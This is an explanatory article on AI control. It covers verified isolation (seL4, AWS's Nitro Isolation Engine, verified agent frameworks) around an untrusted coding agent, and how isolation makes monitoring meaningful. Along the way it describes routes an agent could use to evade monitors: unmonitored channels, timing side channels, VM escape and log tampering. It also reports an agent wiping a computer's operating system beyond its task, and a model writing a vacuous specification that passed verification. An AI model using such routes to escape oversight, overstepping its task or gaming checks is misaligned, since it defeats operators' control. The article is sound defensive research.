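# Verified isolation as one layer of defense around an untrusted AI model

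## What do "AI control", "verified isolation" and "defense in depth" mean?

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that assumes an organization's AI model may be working against it. *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care* (Shlegeris, 2025) distinguishes three ways to deal with that possibility. Developers can try to prevent hostile aims from arising in training, try to detect them before release, or build safeguards that hold even if the model has such aims and hides them well. AI control is the third approach. Shlegeris, who heads the nonprofit Redwood Research, compares such a model to an insider threat, meaning an employee who already has a badge and a login. A large company can't guarantee that it employs no spies, and asking applicants doesn't help because a spy will say no, so its security has to work even with a few spies on the payroll.

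Operators can do this with a model in two broad ways. They can watch what it does, and they can confine it to a place where it can't do much. Verified isolation is confinement backed by a mathematical proof. Defense in depth means using several protections at once, so that one failure does not lead to disaster.

### A coding agent in a virtual machine

Suppose a software company uses an AI coding agent to fix bugs. The agent is a language model that repeatedly issues commands and reads the results until it marks the job as done. Its commands run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that behaves like a separate machine but shares physical hardware with others. Three things connect the virtual machine to the rest of the world. A shared folder holds the company's source code, which the agent reads and changes. A package server supplies the software libraries the code needs. A command interface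 carries the agent's commands in and the results back out, and logs both.

The agent is an *untrusted model*, meaning its operators treat it as possibly working against them, whether or not it is. A *monitor* is a person, a program or another model that inspects what the agent does and can block or report it. The *control protocol* is the set of rules by which the company watches, limits and, if necessary, stops the agent.

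An obvious protocol is to have a person approve every command. Shlegeris's homemade agent first worked this way, waiting for its owner to press Enter before each one. A later version ran commands immediately, because an agent that needs attention every five seconds for something innocuous is not worth having. The same agent, asked only to work out how to connect to another computer, also reinstalled that computer's operating system, and the machine then failed to boot. Most monitoring therefore has to run without a human at each step, and safety depends partly on the agent's isolation.

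A *channel* is any path by which a confined program can affect the outside world or send information to it. The folder, the package server and the command interface are channels that the company built on purpose. A *side channel* is one that nobody built as a channel. For example, the agent's virtual machine shares a processor with other virtual machines, so a heavy computation inside it may slow them down, and a neighbor that measures its own speed can learn something about what the agent is doing.

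The *hypervisor* is the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. It gives each one its own part of the memory and a share of processor time, and it intervenes when a virtual machine tries to access anything beyond that. The hypervisor and the hardware features it relies on make up the *isolation layer*.

The *attack surface* is all the code and interfaces that the confined program can reach and try to misuse. In the example, it includes the parts of the hypervisor that answer requests from the virtual machine, the simulated disk and network card, and the program that serves the shared folder. The attack surface is different from the list of channels. The shared folder is a channel, and it is harmless if it does only what its designers intended, but a flaw in the code that serves it, which is part of the attack surface, could give the confined program access to the whole disk.

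The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for a given security property to hold. For example, the property that the agent can't change any file outside the shared folder depends on the processor, the hypervisor and the program that serves the folder. It doesn't depend on the text editor inside the virtual machine, so bugs in the editor can't break it. The base changes with the property. If the company wants the log to be complete, the base also includes the logging software.

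Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines of code and notes that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines. That implies thousands of bugs, even if code has improved since the rule was coined. An isolation layer that relies on such a system inherits them. The usual remedy is *conventional hardening*, which means removing features, using safer programming languages, testing, and finding and patching bugs.

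Proof is the other remedy. It needs a *specification*, an exact statement of what the code is meant to do. For the hypervisor, one requirement might be that no operation by the agent's virtual machine changes memory that belongs to another virtual machine. A *machine-checked proof* is a mathematical argument, detailed enough for a program to check each step, that the code meets its specification in every case the specification covers. Unlike testing, this includes inputs that no tester thought to try. The first operating-system kernel with such a proof was seL4, the subject of Heiser's article. *Verified isolation* is isolation enforced by code that has a machine-checked proof.

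### Confinement, the reference monitor and the separation kernel

These ideas did not begin with AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to a program written by somebody else. Even if the program can access only what it should, it can harm the customer by not working as advertised or by passing the data to its owner. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for the first harm except certifying the program, but bad output at least gives the customer evidence, while a leak usually leaves none. The *confinement problem* is how to constrain any program so that it cannot leak data.

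The coding agent could cause either kind of harm, by deliberately putting a flaw in the code it delivers or by sending the company's source code to an outsider. Evidence of the flaw would be in the shared folder, but it is only useful if somebody looks.

Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation: a confined program calls no other program. That is sufficient, and it is also useless in practice, because even ordinary requests to an operating system can carry information. (An agent under this rule could neither fetch a library nor hand over a bug fix.) The alternative is to list the channels and deal with each one. Lampson sorted them into three groups:

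| Lampson's group | Lampson's description | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Data that the confined program can write and an unconfined one can read | A temporary file left where other software can see it |
| Legitimate channels | Outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as a bill | The bug fix in the shared folder |
| Covert channels | Effects never intended to carry information, such as load on the system | Slowing down the neighboring virtual machines |

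The operating system can block misuse of storage fairly directly. For the other two groups of channels, Lampson proposed that the customer dictate what goes into each channel and the operating system enforce it, or, where that is too burdensome, that the designers limit how much information can get through. The weak point is the list of channels, since there may be no rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, as Lampson suspected. The same doubt applies to proofs, because a proof can rule out only the channels its specification can describe.

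A year earlier, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, had addressed a closely related problem. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but the usual defense, a barrier around the machine and everyone who used it, did nothing to stop a hostile user already inside. The report used the term "malicious user" for such a person, who has legitimate access and can write and run programs. An untrusted coding agent fits that description well.

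Anderson's answer was the *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a table of what that program may do. (It checks permissions, and has nothing to do with a monitor that judges an AI model's behavior.) The coding agent's row in such a table would be short: read and write the shared folder, fetch from the package server, use the command interface. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that does this checking:

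1. It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise the hostile program will simply alter it.
2. It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security machinery and have to meet the same standard.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

The report applied these requirements to a commercial system, Honeywell's GCOS III. The hardware confined each program to its own memory, but this check lapsed whenever the operating system acted on a program's behalf, which broke the second requirement. If the operating system itself was counted as the checking mechanism, it broke the third, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to qualify. The system also failed the first requirement, since attackers hired to break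 in had already succeeded several times.

Anderson also wrote that when such attackers find flaws, their client learns about those flaws but cannot conclude that there are no more, and when they find none, the system's security remains unknown. He therefore asked anyone who wanted a system certified to prove that the design is secure and demonstrate that the finished system corresponds to it. One of the two layouts the report recommended exploring was a small security kernel that gives each user a virtual machine, which is roughly the arrangement around the coding agent.

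The kernels that followed tried to enforce one security policy over a whole system, but software for ordinary jobs such as printing had to break the policy to be useful. Designers made exceptions for these "trusted processes", and then had to verify the exceptions too. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) proposed designing the system as a set of separate boxes joined by a few wires, then writing a kernel whose only task is to make a single computer behave so much like those boxes that the software in them cannot detect the difference. Rushby called this a *separation kernel*. The kernel contains no policy, so particular boxes make any policy decisions the system needs.

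Rushby's main illustration was a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. One box handles readable data from the computer, another connects to the network, and an encryption unit sits between them. A second line bypasses the encryption because the two boxes must exchange addressing information. The software in the first box was too large and complex to verify, so the design puts a small "censor" on the bypass to check that what goes through looks like addressing information and not like user data. The two boxes may communicate through the encryption unit and the bypass, but they must have no other connection.

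Verified isolation can use the same design for AI control, with the coding agent in place of the first box and a monitor in place of the censor. This design doesn't require anyone to verify the agent, which nobody can currently do. The kernel guarantees that the components communicate only through the permitted channels, and the monitor watches what passes through them.

How does one prove that there are no other wires? Rushby's method is to cut the permitted ones on paper. If two boxes communicate through a shared object, give each its own private copy instead. If they are now completely isolated, the shared object was the only channel between them. What remains is to prove complete isolation, and here Rushby gave exact conditions. Let *s* be the state of the real computer, *A(s)* the part of it that makes up the agent's virtual machine, and *B(s)* the part that makes up a neighbor's. Suppose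 the computer carries out an operation for the agent and moves from *s* to *s′*. Then:

- *A(s′)* must be exactly the state that a private computer, starting from *A(s)*, would have reached by an operation of its own.
- *B(s′) = B(s)*: the neighbor's machine has not changed at all.

Four more conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation. The second condition above is close to what later work calls *noninterference*, the property that the actions of one part of a system do not affect what another part can observe.

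A working kernel of this type already existed at a British military laboratory. It took up about 5,000 words of memory on a PDP-11 minicomputer, and its builders had kept it that small by omitting features. It had no scheduler, so each box ran until it yielded the processor, and it did not allow devices to write to memory directly. A cloud provider would find either restriction hard to accept.

### Layers with holes

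Suppose the company has a decent monitor and a decent hypervisor, but neither is perfect. The case for having both is usually made with an analogy from *Human error* (Reason, 2000), which compares the defenses of a hospital or a power station to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, but accidents happen when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

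Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are slips and violations by people on the spot, such as an engineer at the software company pasting a password into the shared folder. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers built in earlier, such as a flaw in a hypervisor, and they may lie dormant for years. People can find and remove latent conditions before anything goes wrong. A proof is an unusually thorough search for one kind of latent condition, but it doesn't prevent active failures such as pasting the password.

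The value of adding a second layer of defense depends on how often the layers fail together. If they fail independently, the chance that an attack passes all of them is the product of the chances that it passes each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that enthusiasts for layered defense tend to skip this arithmetic. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the two extremes. If ten layers each fail 10% of the time, independently, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they always fail on the same occasions, the combined chance of failure is still 10%, and nine of the layers add nothing.

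Real systems lie somewhere between, and the general formula for two layers shows what decides it:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

The last term is the main concern, because a hypervisor that rarely fails in general may fail quite often when the monitor has failed too. Accident analysts call a shared cause of such failures a common failure mode, and PSNet's *Swiss cheese model*, a glossary entry on patient safety, describes coinciding failures as distressingly common in health care. The coding agent's surroundings could easily contain a shared cause. If the logging software runs on the same hypervisor as the agent, a single flaw in that hypervisor may let the agent escape and edit the log.

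A further problem with the Swiss cheese model is that it directs attention to randomness rather than deliberate action, as Perneger (2005) points out in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*. Its holes line up by chance, but a capable untrusted AI model can look for a place where they already line up. A failure rate measured on ordinary accidents may therefore be a poor predictor of how well the same layers work against such a model. Shlegeris recommends assuming that the AI model will be good at finding the flaws in a protocol, much as cryptographers assume that the enemy knows everything about a cipher except the key.

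Dung and Mai argue that a layer whose failures are largely unrelated to those of the other layers can deserve priority over a more reliable layer that fails when the others do. They analyze seven techniques for training or designing safe models and tentatively conclude that many of the failure modes are shared. They leave monitoring and similar measures out of the analysis, but consider them promising additions because they work so differently from the seven techniques.

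An isolation layer is a candidate of this kind because a hypervisor works the same way however persuasive or well-behaved the agent inside it appears. But the company would have put its agent in a virtual machine even without a proof, and a well-maintained ordinary hypervisor already stops most of what a verified one would. The question is what the proof adds.

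## What does an isolation proof establish, and what does it assume?

An isolation proof provides a theorem about every run of the isolation layer and lists the conditions under which the theorem holds. For seL4, the kernel that Heiser describes, researchers first specified what the kernel should do, then proved that its code does that and nothing else, and finally proved that a kernel that behaves as specified keeps programs apart.

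### From the specification to the code

The *abstract specification* of a kernel is a state machine. A state records the contents of memory, the processor's registers and the kernel's own bookkeeping. A transition is an event such as an interrupt, a program writing to its own memory, or a *system call*, which is a request from a program to the kernel. The specification gives the permitted results of each event but not how the code achieves them.

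The code *refines* the specification if it never produces a result that the specification rules out. Let *reach(M, s, e)* be the set of observable states that a machine *M* can get to from state *s* through the sequence of events *e*. Refinement is the claim that, for every *s* and every *e*:

*reach(code, s, e) ⊆ reach(specification, s, e)*

Suppose the coding agent's virtual machine asks the kernel for another page of memory. The specification might permit only two results: the kernel grants the page, or it returns an error and changes nothing. If the code returned the error but also overwrote a neighbor's memory, it would reach a state the specification doesn't permit, and the refinement proof would fail. Nobody has to search separately for buffer overflows, because any overflow that did damage would make the proof fail in the same way.

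Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, counted 4,970 lines in the specification and 8,830 in the C code. Isabelle/HOL, a program known as a *proof assistant*, checks the proof. Every theorem must pass through a small core of Isabelle, so a bug elsewhere in the program can't let a false proof through.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe the full chain, which has more links, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*. A more detailed, executable specification sits between the abstract specification and the C code. On some processors, automatic tools also prove that the compiled machine code behaves like the C code. A compiler bug that changed the kernel's behavior would make this proof fail, so the compiler is no longer part of the trusted computing base.

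Refinement alone doesn't guarantee isolation, because code can perfectly refine a specification that lets every program read all of memory. The seL4 team therefore proved security properties about the specification, which is far simpler to reason about than C, and then used refinement to show that those properties also hold for the code.

Confidentiality proved for a specification may not hold for code that refines it. Suppose a specification lets a request return either 0 or 1. Code that returns one bit of a neighboring program's password refines that specification, since every answer is a 0 or a 1. Murray and colleagues avoided this by choosing a definition of confidentiality under which the specification can't leave open any choice whose outcome a program could see. They then had to make the seL4 specification more precise, because in several places the kernel based visible choices on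 internal data that the specification had left out. Each of these places had shown up in the proof as a possible leak.

### Integrity

Integrity limits what a program can change. In seL4, a program can act on an object only through a *capability*, a token that combines a reference to the object with a set of rights. The kernel stores the tokens, and programs can't forge them. An access policy records the rights that each compartment, or *partition*, holds over each of the others.

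The isolation proof combines two theorems. *Authority confinement* means that no sequence of steps gives a partition more rights than the policy allows. *Integrity* means that every change the running program makes falls within its rights. In an example from Murray and colleagues, partition 2 may read one page of partition 1's memory, and partition 1 may send notifications to partition 2. Nothing partition 2 does, including making system calls, changes anything in partition 1.

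### Noninterference, and a toy system to check it on

Confidentiality is harder to state because a single run can't reveal a leak. If the agent receives a 1, we can't tell whether it depended on a secret without comparing the run with another in which the secret is different. Noninterference is based on this comparison.

The definition needs some notation. Write *s ∼p t* if the states *s* and *t* look the same to partition *p*, so that everything *p* can read has the same value in both. Write *p ⇝ q* if the policy permits information to flow from *p* to *q*, and *cur(s)* for the partition whose turn it is to run in state *s*. The version that Murray and colleagues proved for seL4 requires the following for all reachable states *s* and *t* and every partition *p*. If

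- *s ∼p t*,
- *s* and *t* agree on the scheduler's private data, so that the same partition runs in both, and
- *s ∼cur(s) t*, in case *cur(s) ⇝ p*,

then *s′ ∼p t′* for every state *s′* that can follow *s* and every state *t′* that can follow *t*.

What partition *p* sees next can depend only on what *p* sees now, on the schedule, and on the running partition if the policy lets that partition send to *p*. This condition covers one step at a time, but it is equivalent to a statement about runs of any length.

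A toy system with two partitions, an agent A and a monitor M, shows how the check works. The partitions take turns on a fixed schedule. The agent has a private bit *a* and the monitor has a private bit *m*, and either bit can start as 0 or 1. A queue *q* holds one message (0 or 1) or is empty. The agent can see *a*, and the monitor can see *m* and *q*. The policy, A ⇝ M, allows information to flow from the agent to the monitor but not back.

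On the agent's turn, the kernel copies *a* into the queue and overwrites whatever was there. On the monitor's turn, the kernel empties the queue if *m* = 1 and leaves it alone if *m* = 0. That gives four cases:

| Whose turn | Observer | What matches beforehand | Does the observer's view still match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent | *a* | Yes, *a* doesn't change |
| Agent | Monitor | *m*, *q* and, because A ⇝ M, also *a* | Yes, the new *q* equals *a* |
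| Monitor | Monitor | *m* and *q* | Yes, the new *q* depends only on these |
| Monitor | Agent | *a* | Yes, the monitor's turn doesn't affect *a* |

The system passes, but it fails if we add a convenience that a programmer might want. When the queue still holds an old message, the kernel now keeps it, drops the new one and returns "full" to the agent. Otherwise it returns "sent". Suppose *a* = 0 in two runs, but *m* = 1 in one and *m* = 0 in the other. On its first turn, the agent gets "sent" in both. The monitor then empties the queue in only one run, so on its next turn the agent gets "sent" in that run and "full" in the other. The agent has learned *m* through a queue that was supposed to carry information only to the monitor. The top row of the table fails because two states that looked the same to the agent no longer do.

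Real kernels have the same difficulty. One of seL4's message mechanisms makes the sender wait for the receiver. That wait passes information back to the sender, so the policy has to treat the mechanism as a two-way channel. For the mechanism without waiting, Murray and colleagues had to show that the effects visible to the sender don't depend on the state of the receiving end. They rank this among the hardest parts of the proof.

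The third condition of the definition allows for the permitted flow. If two states differ only in *a*, they look the same to the monitor before the agent's turn and different afterward, which would normally count as a leak. But because the agent may send to the monitor, the condition applies only to pairs of states in which *a* matches, which excludes this pair.

This permission is all or nothing, so it would also allow a kernel that copied the agent's entire memory into the queue. A finer version specifies which value may be released. Suppose the agent has two bits, *a₁* and *a₂*, and the policy releases only *a₁*. The third condition then becomes "*a₁* has the same value in *s* and *t*". A kernel that sends *a₁* still passes, but one that sends *a₂* fails, because two states can agree on *a₁* and differ in *a₂*. Deliberate release of this kind is called *declassification*.

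With a third partition, an outside connection O, the definition can also express a checkpoint. The policy allows A ⇝ M and M ⇝ O but not A ⇝ O. If the agent runs before the monitor, the agent may influence O through the monitor, but if the agent runs after the monitor, its turn cannot affect O. Any information about the agent that reaches O must therefore have come through the monitor. The theorem does not establish whether the monitor inspected that information properly.

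### Why the program inside makes no difference

These conditions don't depend on which program runs in a partition. The program is stored in memory as part of the state, and the theorem holds for every state the system can reach. Murray and colleagues assumed that all software outside the kernel becomes malicious and colludes once the system has been set up. In their model, this software can execute any instructions and attempt any system call. It has full information about the system's code and configuration and lacks only the contents of the other partitions.

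An AI model adds nothing to that list. A more capable model is better at searching for a sequence of instructions that breaks the isolation, but no such sequence exists if the theorem and its assumptions hold. For the attacks that the theorem covers, the operators therefore don't need to estimate how capable the model is or whether it is hiding some of its ability.

Attackers have also tested seL4's isolation in practice. Klein and colleagues report on a US military research program in which professional attackers got full control of a Linux virtual machine on an autonomous helicopter whose mission computer ran seL4. They could not break out of the virtual machine, although they had succeeded against baseline versions of the program's test vehicles. This result is encouraging, and it comes from real hardware rather than the model of hardware that a proof relies on, but a stronger attacker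 might have broken out.

### What seL4's proofs cover

The seL4 proofs apply to particular configurations on particular processors, although people often call seL4 "verified" without qualification. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with two 2026 results from its *seL4 News*, the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm and the correctness proof for the real-time version on RISC-V. The information on binary proofs comes from Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* and Heiser's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021).

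| Configuration | Hypervisor mode | Properties proved | Lowest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | No | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality | Binary |
| 32-bit Arm as hypervisor | Yes | Functional correctness | C source |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality | C source |
| 64-bit RISC-V | No | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality | Binary |
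| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | No | Functional correctness | C source |
| 64-bit Intel | No | Functional correctness | C source |

*Functional correctness* is the refinement result. *Hypervisor mode* is the processor feature that lets a kernel run ordinary operating systems in virtual machines. (Without it, a partition can still run a specially modified Linux.)

Only the 64-bit Arm row has both hypervisor mode and the security proofs, and even with that option the software company in the running example would still have to trust the compiler. On an Intel server, it would get a proof of functional correctness, but no hypervisor mode or isolation theorem. Heiser notes that the proofs cover only one processor core. A server that runs many agents has dozens, and verification of a multicore version is still in progress.

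The confidentiality theorem also restricts how the system can be configured. Partitions must run on a fixed schedule, because a schedule that depended on one partition's activity would reveal that activity to the others. Device drivers must poll their devices, because the kernel does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's. Nobody can remove a channel between partitions once it exists. This last restriction came out of the proof work. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears, so a partition that gave up its own capability could detect whether another partition still held one. According to Murray and colleagues, nobody had explicitly considered that channel before, even though some of the team had worked with seL4 for years.

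According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, confidentiality also holds only between the domains of the kernel's scheduler, not between arbitrary programs. If a company put its agent and its monitor in the same domain, the confidentiality theorem would not cover that pair, even though the kernel is verified.

According to the same document, no functional correctness defects have been found in the verified code since 2009. The count comes from the kernel's own foundation and includes only departures from the specification, not flaws in the specification itself. Still, few programs of around 10,000 lines have a comparable record.

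### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines that share physical servers. Since 2017, a program called the Nitro Hypervisor has isolated the virtual machines from each other, but it also contains device drivers, business logic and AWS-specific features, and it was not designed to be verified. AWS moved the isolation into a small new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, instead of trying to verify the whole hypervisor. The engine became generally available in June 2026 on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor, where it is always on.

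The split follows Rushby's separation kernel. According to Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, the hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create, how much memory each gets and when each runs, but it no longer has the privilege to carry out those decisions. It must request any operation on a virtual machine's state from the engine, which checks each request before acting.

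According to *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025), the engine can enforce this because it sits beneath the hypervisor and controls the tables that determine which memory each virtual machine can reach. The processor takes two steps to translate every memory address that a virtual machine uses. The operating system inside the machine controls the first step, and the second uses the engine's tables to turn the result into a location in physical memory. A bug in the large hypervisor might lead it to request that one customer's memory appear in another customer's machine, but the engine should refuse.

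This takes the hypervisor out of the trusted computing base for secrecy and integrity, but not for availability, because the hypervisor decides when each virtual machine runs and can stop running any of them. If the company's monitor ran in its own virtual machine, a faulty or compromised hypervisor could leave it without processor time, and none of the properties AWS lists would rule this out.

The AWS team proved several properties in Isabelle/HOL:

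- *Functional correctness.* Each operation has a contract: if certain conditions hold beforehand, the operation finishes and certain conditions hold afterward. For example, if a virtual processor that is already running asks to be turned on, the engine returns the error "already on" and everything else stays as it was. The contracts also rule out memory errors and crashes.
- *Confidentiality.* If two states look the same to an observer before a step, they look the same afterward, "up to permitted declassification flows", in the words of Chong, Dockins and colleagues. This is noninterference with deliberate releases, as in the two-bit version of the toy system.
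- *Integrity.* Operations on one virtual machine don't affect the private state of another.

The proof has the same layers as seL4's. The top layer is a model in which each request to the engine is a single indivisible step, and refinement connects this model to the detailed contracts. The engineers wrote the engine in a subset of the Rust programming language that leaves out features that are hard to reason about. Graviton5 has 192 cores, so many requests can arrive at once, and the team separately verified the locks that coordinate them, using other tools.

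The proof does not yet cover the whole engine. Mulligan's December 2025 announcement described functional correctness as covering all operations, but the accounts from 2026 are narrower. Chong and colleagues list the ones covered as the main requests for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility requests, and part of the code that handles *aborts*, the exceptions a processor raises when an access to memory fails. They say two large areas are still to come, the management of PCI devices, which include network cards and storage, and the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers interrupts to virtual machines. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, likewise limits the verified part to the requests for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine.

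The proof covers the Rust source but not the compiled code, so AWS customers have to trust the Rust compiler. They also have to take AWS's word that the proof exists and covers what AWS says it covers, whereas anyone can download seL4's proofs and run the checker. This difference matters because the appeal of the technique is that a machine can check the argument. Saidi writes that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's code and proofs, which would remove much of the difference.

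### Proving an agent framework instead of a machine

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies the same idea higher in the software stack, to the *agent framework*, which is the software that turns a language model's output into actions such as reading a file or calling a tool. The framework is ordinary code, so it can have a specification and a proof.

The proof represents the model as a procedure with no body in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier has no information about this procedure except its return type, here an "action", so the proof has to work for every possible action. The verified framework, PocketFlow, is very small, and the interface used in the proof has four kinds of action. The policy permits reading files only inside a given workspace, calling only tools on an approved list, and taking only a limited number of steps.

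The theorem has two premises. The first is that an abstract model of the framework obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. The second is that each step of the concrete model matches an abstract step with the same action, in a way that preserves the policy. The proof takes any sequence of actions, however the AI model chose it, and replays it in the abstract model. Each abstract step obeys the policy, so the matching concrete step does too.

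The PocketFlow proof also covers an AI model of any ability, for the same reason, but it guarantees something different from machine isolation. Machine isolation concerns memory and registers. It holds even if the agent writes and runs its own machine code, but it can't express rules about a "workspace" or an "approved tool". The PocketFlow proof can express such rules, but it holds only if every effect the agent has on the outside world passes through the framework's interface, a condition Moon and Varshney call *effect exclusivity*. The theorem would not cover an agent that found another way to open a file.

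In the running example, the coding agent's main action is to run a command, which can do nearly anything. Moon and Varshney concede that when an interface includes such a general-purpose action, the guarantee is only as strong as the limits on that action. For an agent that chooses from a short menu, such as approving or refusing refunds, the framework proof could be very useful. For a coding agent, most of the protection has to come from the virtual machine, which can also provide the effect exclusivity that a framework proof needs. Moon and Varshney recommend using both a framework proof and a sandbox. They classify sandboxes as audited rather than verified, but some sandboxes have now been verified.

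The framework theorem also provides weaker protection for secrets. Its policy applies to each step of a single run, so it can forbid a particular tool, but it doesn't compare pairs of runs as noninterference does. If the policy permits reading a confidential file and also permits a tool that sends messages, an agent may read the file and then send a message.

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs for PocketFlow, and one result shows that a successful check can establish less than it appears to. In a test on a second workflow, the template for the safety rules had no field for the kind of action that mattered. When the model writing the specification had access to the code, it left the nearest field empty, so the rule about that field was trivially true because nothing could violate it. The proof still passed Dafny, and the specification passed three automatic quality checks.

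### The stated assumptions

Each of these theorems depends on assumptions. The main source for seL4's is the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*. For the Nitro proof, Saidi gives the compiler and the hardware as examples and refers to a white paper for the rest, so a dash in the table means that the announcements don't settle that point.

| | seL4 | Nitro Isolation Engine | Containment Verification |
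|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Works as the formal model describes, including caches | Works as specified | Not modeled |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines, assumed correct | – | Not modeled |
| Other trusted code | About 340 lines of assembly on Arm; the compiler, where there is no binary proof | Rust compiler; parts of the engine not yet verified | Dafny's verifier and compiler; the code that passes actions in; the Python runtime and everything below it |
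| Configuration | Initial rights match the policy; fixed schedule and channels | – | Every outside effect passes through the interface |
| Devices | None writes to memory directly, or those that do behave | Management of PCI devices not yet covered | Not modeled |
| Timing | Not covered | Handled by a separate design rule | Not modeled |

The entry on devices is a serious restriction for a server. Network cards and disks normally write to memory without going through the processor's checks, so under seL4 the drivers for these devices must be verified separately. Modern hardware can confine a device to part of memory, but none of seL4's verified configurations covers that feature.

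The proof also rests on a less obvious assumption about the kernel's own use of memory. The hardware that translates addresses for programs can also affect what the kernel reads and writes. The seL4 team proved a set of conditions that should prevent problems, but did not machine-check that the set is complete. The seL4 Foundation acknowledges that users have to trust the people who drew up the list to have got it right.

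None of the three proofs covers timing. The model behind seL4's confidentiality theorem includes memory and registers but no clock finer than the scheduler's ticks, so the theorem covers leaks through stored data but not leaks through how long something takes. AWS deals with part of the problem by never letting customers' virtual machines share the processor caches closest to a core, according to its *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*. Sison (2026) describes work to add timing to seL4's existing proofs. That work also depends on processor makers, because some of the chips that researchers have examined offer no way to clear all the state that one program leaves behind for the next.

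## How does isolation make monitoring worth more?

Even if all of those assumptions hold, the proof doesn't stop the coding agent from putting a harmful bug fix in the shared folder, because the company lets the agent write there. The monitor has to catch the bad fix. The central argument for verified isolation is that it makes the monitor's test results apply to everything the agent can do to the outside world, not just the part somebody happened to be watching.

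### The argument step by step

Say the company's staff write 100 harmful code changes to test the monitor, and the monitor catches 95. The company would like to conclude that the monitor will catch about 95% of whatever harm the real agent attempts. That takes several steps:

1. A monitor can judge only what reaches it, so the 95% applies only to harmful changes that pass through the monitor.
2. An untrusted model may look for a path that avoids the monitor, and it needs only one.
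3. An isolation layer can remove every path out of the virtual machine except those the company has chosen, and the company can put the monitor on all of those.
4. The 95% can therefore describe the agent's behavior as a whole only if the isolation holds.

If 1% of a factory's goods skip inspection, that gap lets through defects in at most 1% of the goods. But an AI agent that knows about an unmonitored channel can send all of its harmful work through it, which makes the monitor's accuracy on everything else irrelevant.

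Even with complete coverage, the 95% could be too high if the staff's harmful changes were easier to spot than the agent's would be. Isolation doesn't affect how hard the agent's changes are to spot.

These steps apply to any isolation that holds, whether or not it has been proved to hold. A proof gives a different reason to believe that the model has no way around the monitor. People trust an ordinary hypervisor because capable people have looked for flaws and patched what they found, which is the kind of evidence Anderson considered insufficient. A verified hypervisor comes with a theorem and a list of assumptions that people can examine one at a time.

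Security engineers used this reasoning long before anyone applied it to AI. *The MILS Component Integration Approach to Secure Information Sharing* (Boettcher, DeLong and colleagues, 2008) revisits Rushby's encryption device, whose one rule is that unencrypted data must never reach the outside network. If the device runs as ordinary software on one processor, enforcing this rule depends on the operating system, the network code, the compiler and every application, because any of them could contain a hidden route around the encryption. If it runs on a separation kernel, enforcement depends only on the kernel and a few small components that handle encryption and the bypass. Boettcher and colleagues define a good architecture as one that simplifies the argument that the system is secure.

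They also explain why older security kernels couldn't force an agent's output to go through the monitor. Those kernels enforced policies based on levels of secrecy, which are transitive. If information may flow from the agent to the monitor and from the monitor to the outside, it may also flow directly from the agent to the outside. Such a policy can't express the requirement that information reach the outside only through the monitor, but the version of noninterference that seL4 satisfies can.

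*Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems* (Andronick, Klein and Murray, 2012) describes a plan for turning this into one theorem about an entire system built on seL4. Like seL4's isolation theorems, the security proof does not depend on what the untrusted components do, but it also needs a proof that each trusted component's code behaves as its model describes. In AI control, the monitor is a trusted component, and if it is a language model, nobody can supply that proof. The theorem can cover the route to the monitor, but the company can only measure how often the monitor's verdicts are right.

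### Tamper-proof and always invoked

CSF Tools' *AC-25* shows that the US government's catalog of security controls still includes Anderson's reference monitor, defined in nearly the same words (tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough to analyze completely). However, none of the catalog's low, moderate and high baselines requires one.

Isolation can make an AI monitor tamper-proof in Anderson's sense. If the monitor runs in a compartment of its own, the integrity theorem implies that the agent can't change the monitor's code, its memory or its stored verdicts. (The agent may still mislead the monitor with what it sends through a permitted channel.)

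The monitor is always invoked only if the agent has no way out except the permitted channels and each of those channels leads to the monitor. The isolation layer can guarantee the first condition, but the second depends on how the company sets up the system. A verified kernel will enforce even an access policy that connects the agent directly to the internet.

A language model with billions of parameters is too large to analyze, so designers usually divide the work between a gate and a judge. The gate is a short program that holds every outgoing item until the judge, which is the language model, approves it. The gate could meet all of Anderson's requirements for the rule "nothing leaves without approval", but isolation does not make the judge's approvals more reliable.

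### Every path out of the virtual machine

In the running example, suppose the monitor reads every command and every change to the shared folder, and the package server logs requests but nobody reads the log. The company now replaces its ordinary hypervisor with a verified one.

| Path out of the virtual machine | Watched? | Effect of the verified layer |
|---|---|---|
| Command interface | Yes | Leaves it open |
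| Files in the shared folder | Yes | Leaves them open |
| Requests to the package server | Logged, not read | Leaves them open |
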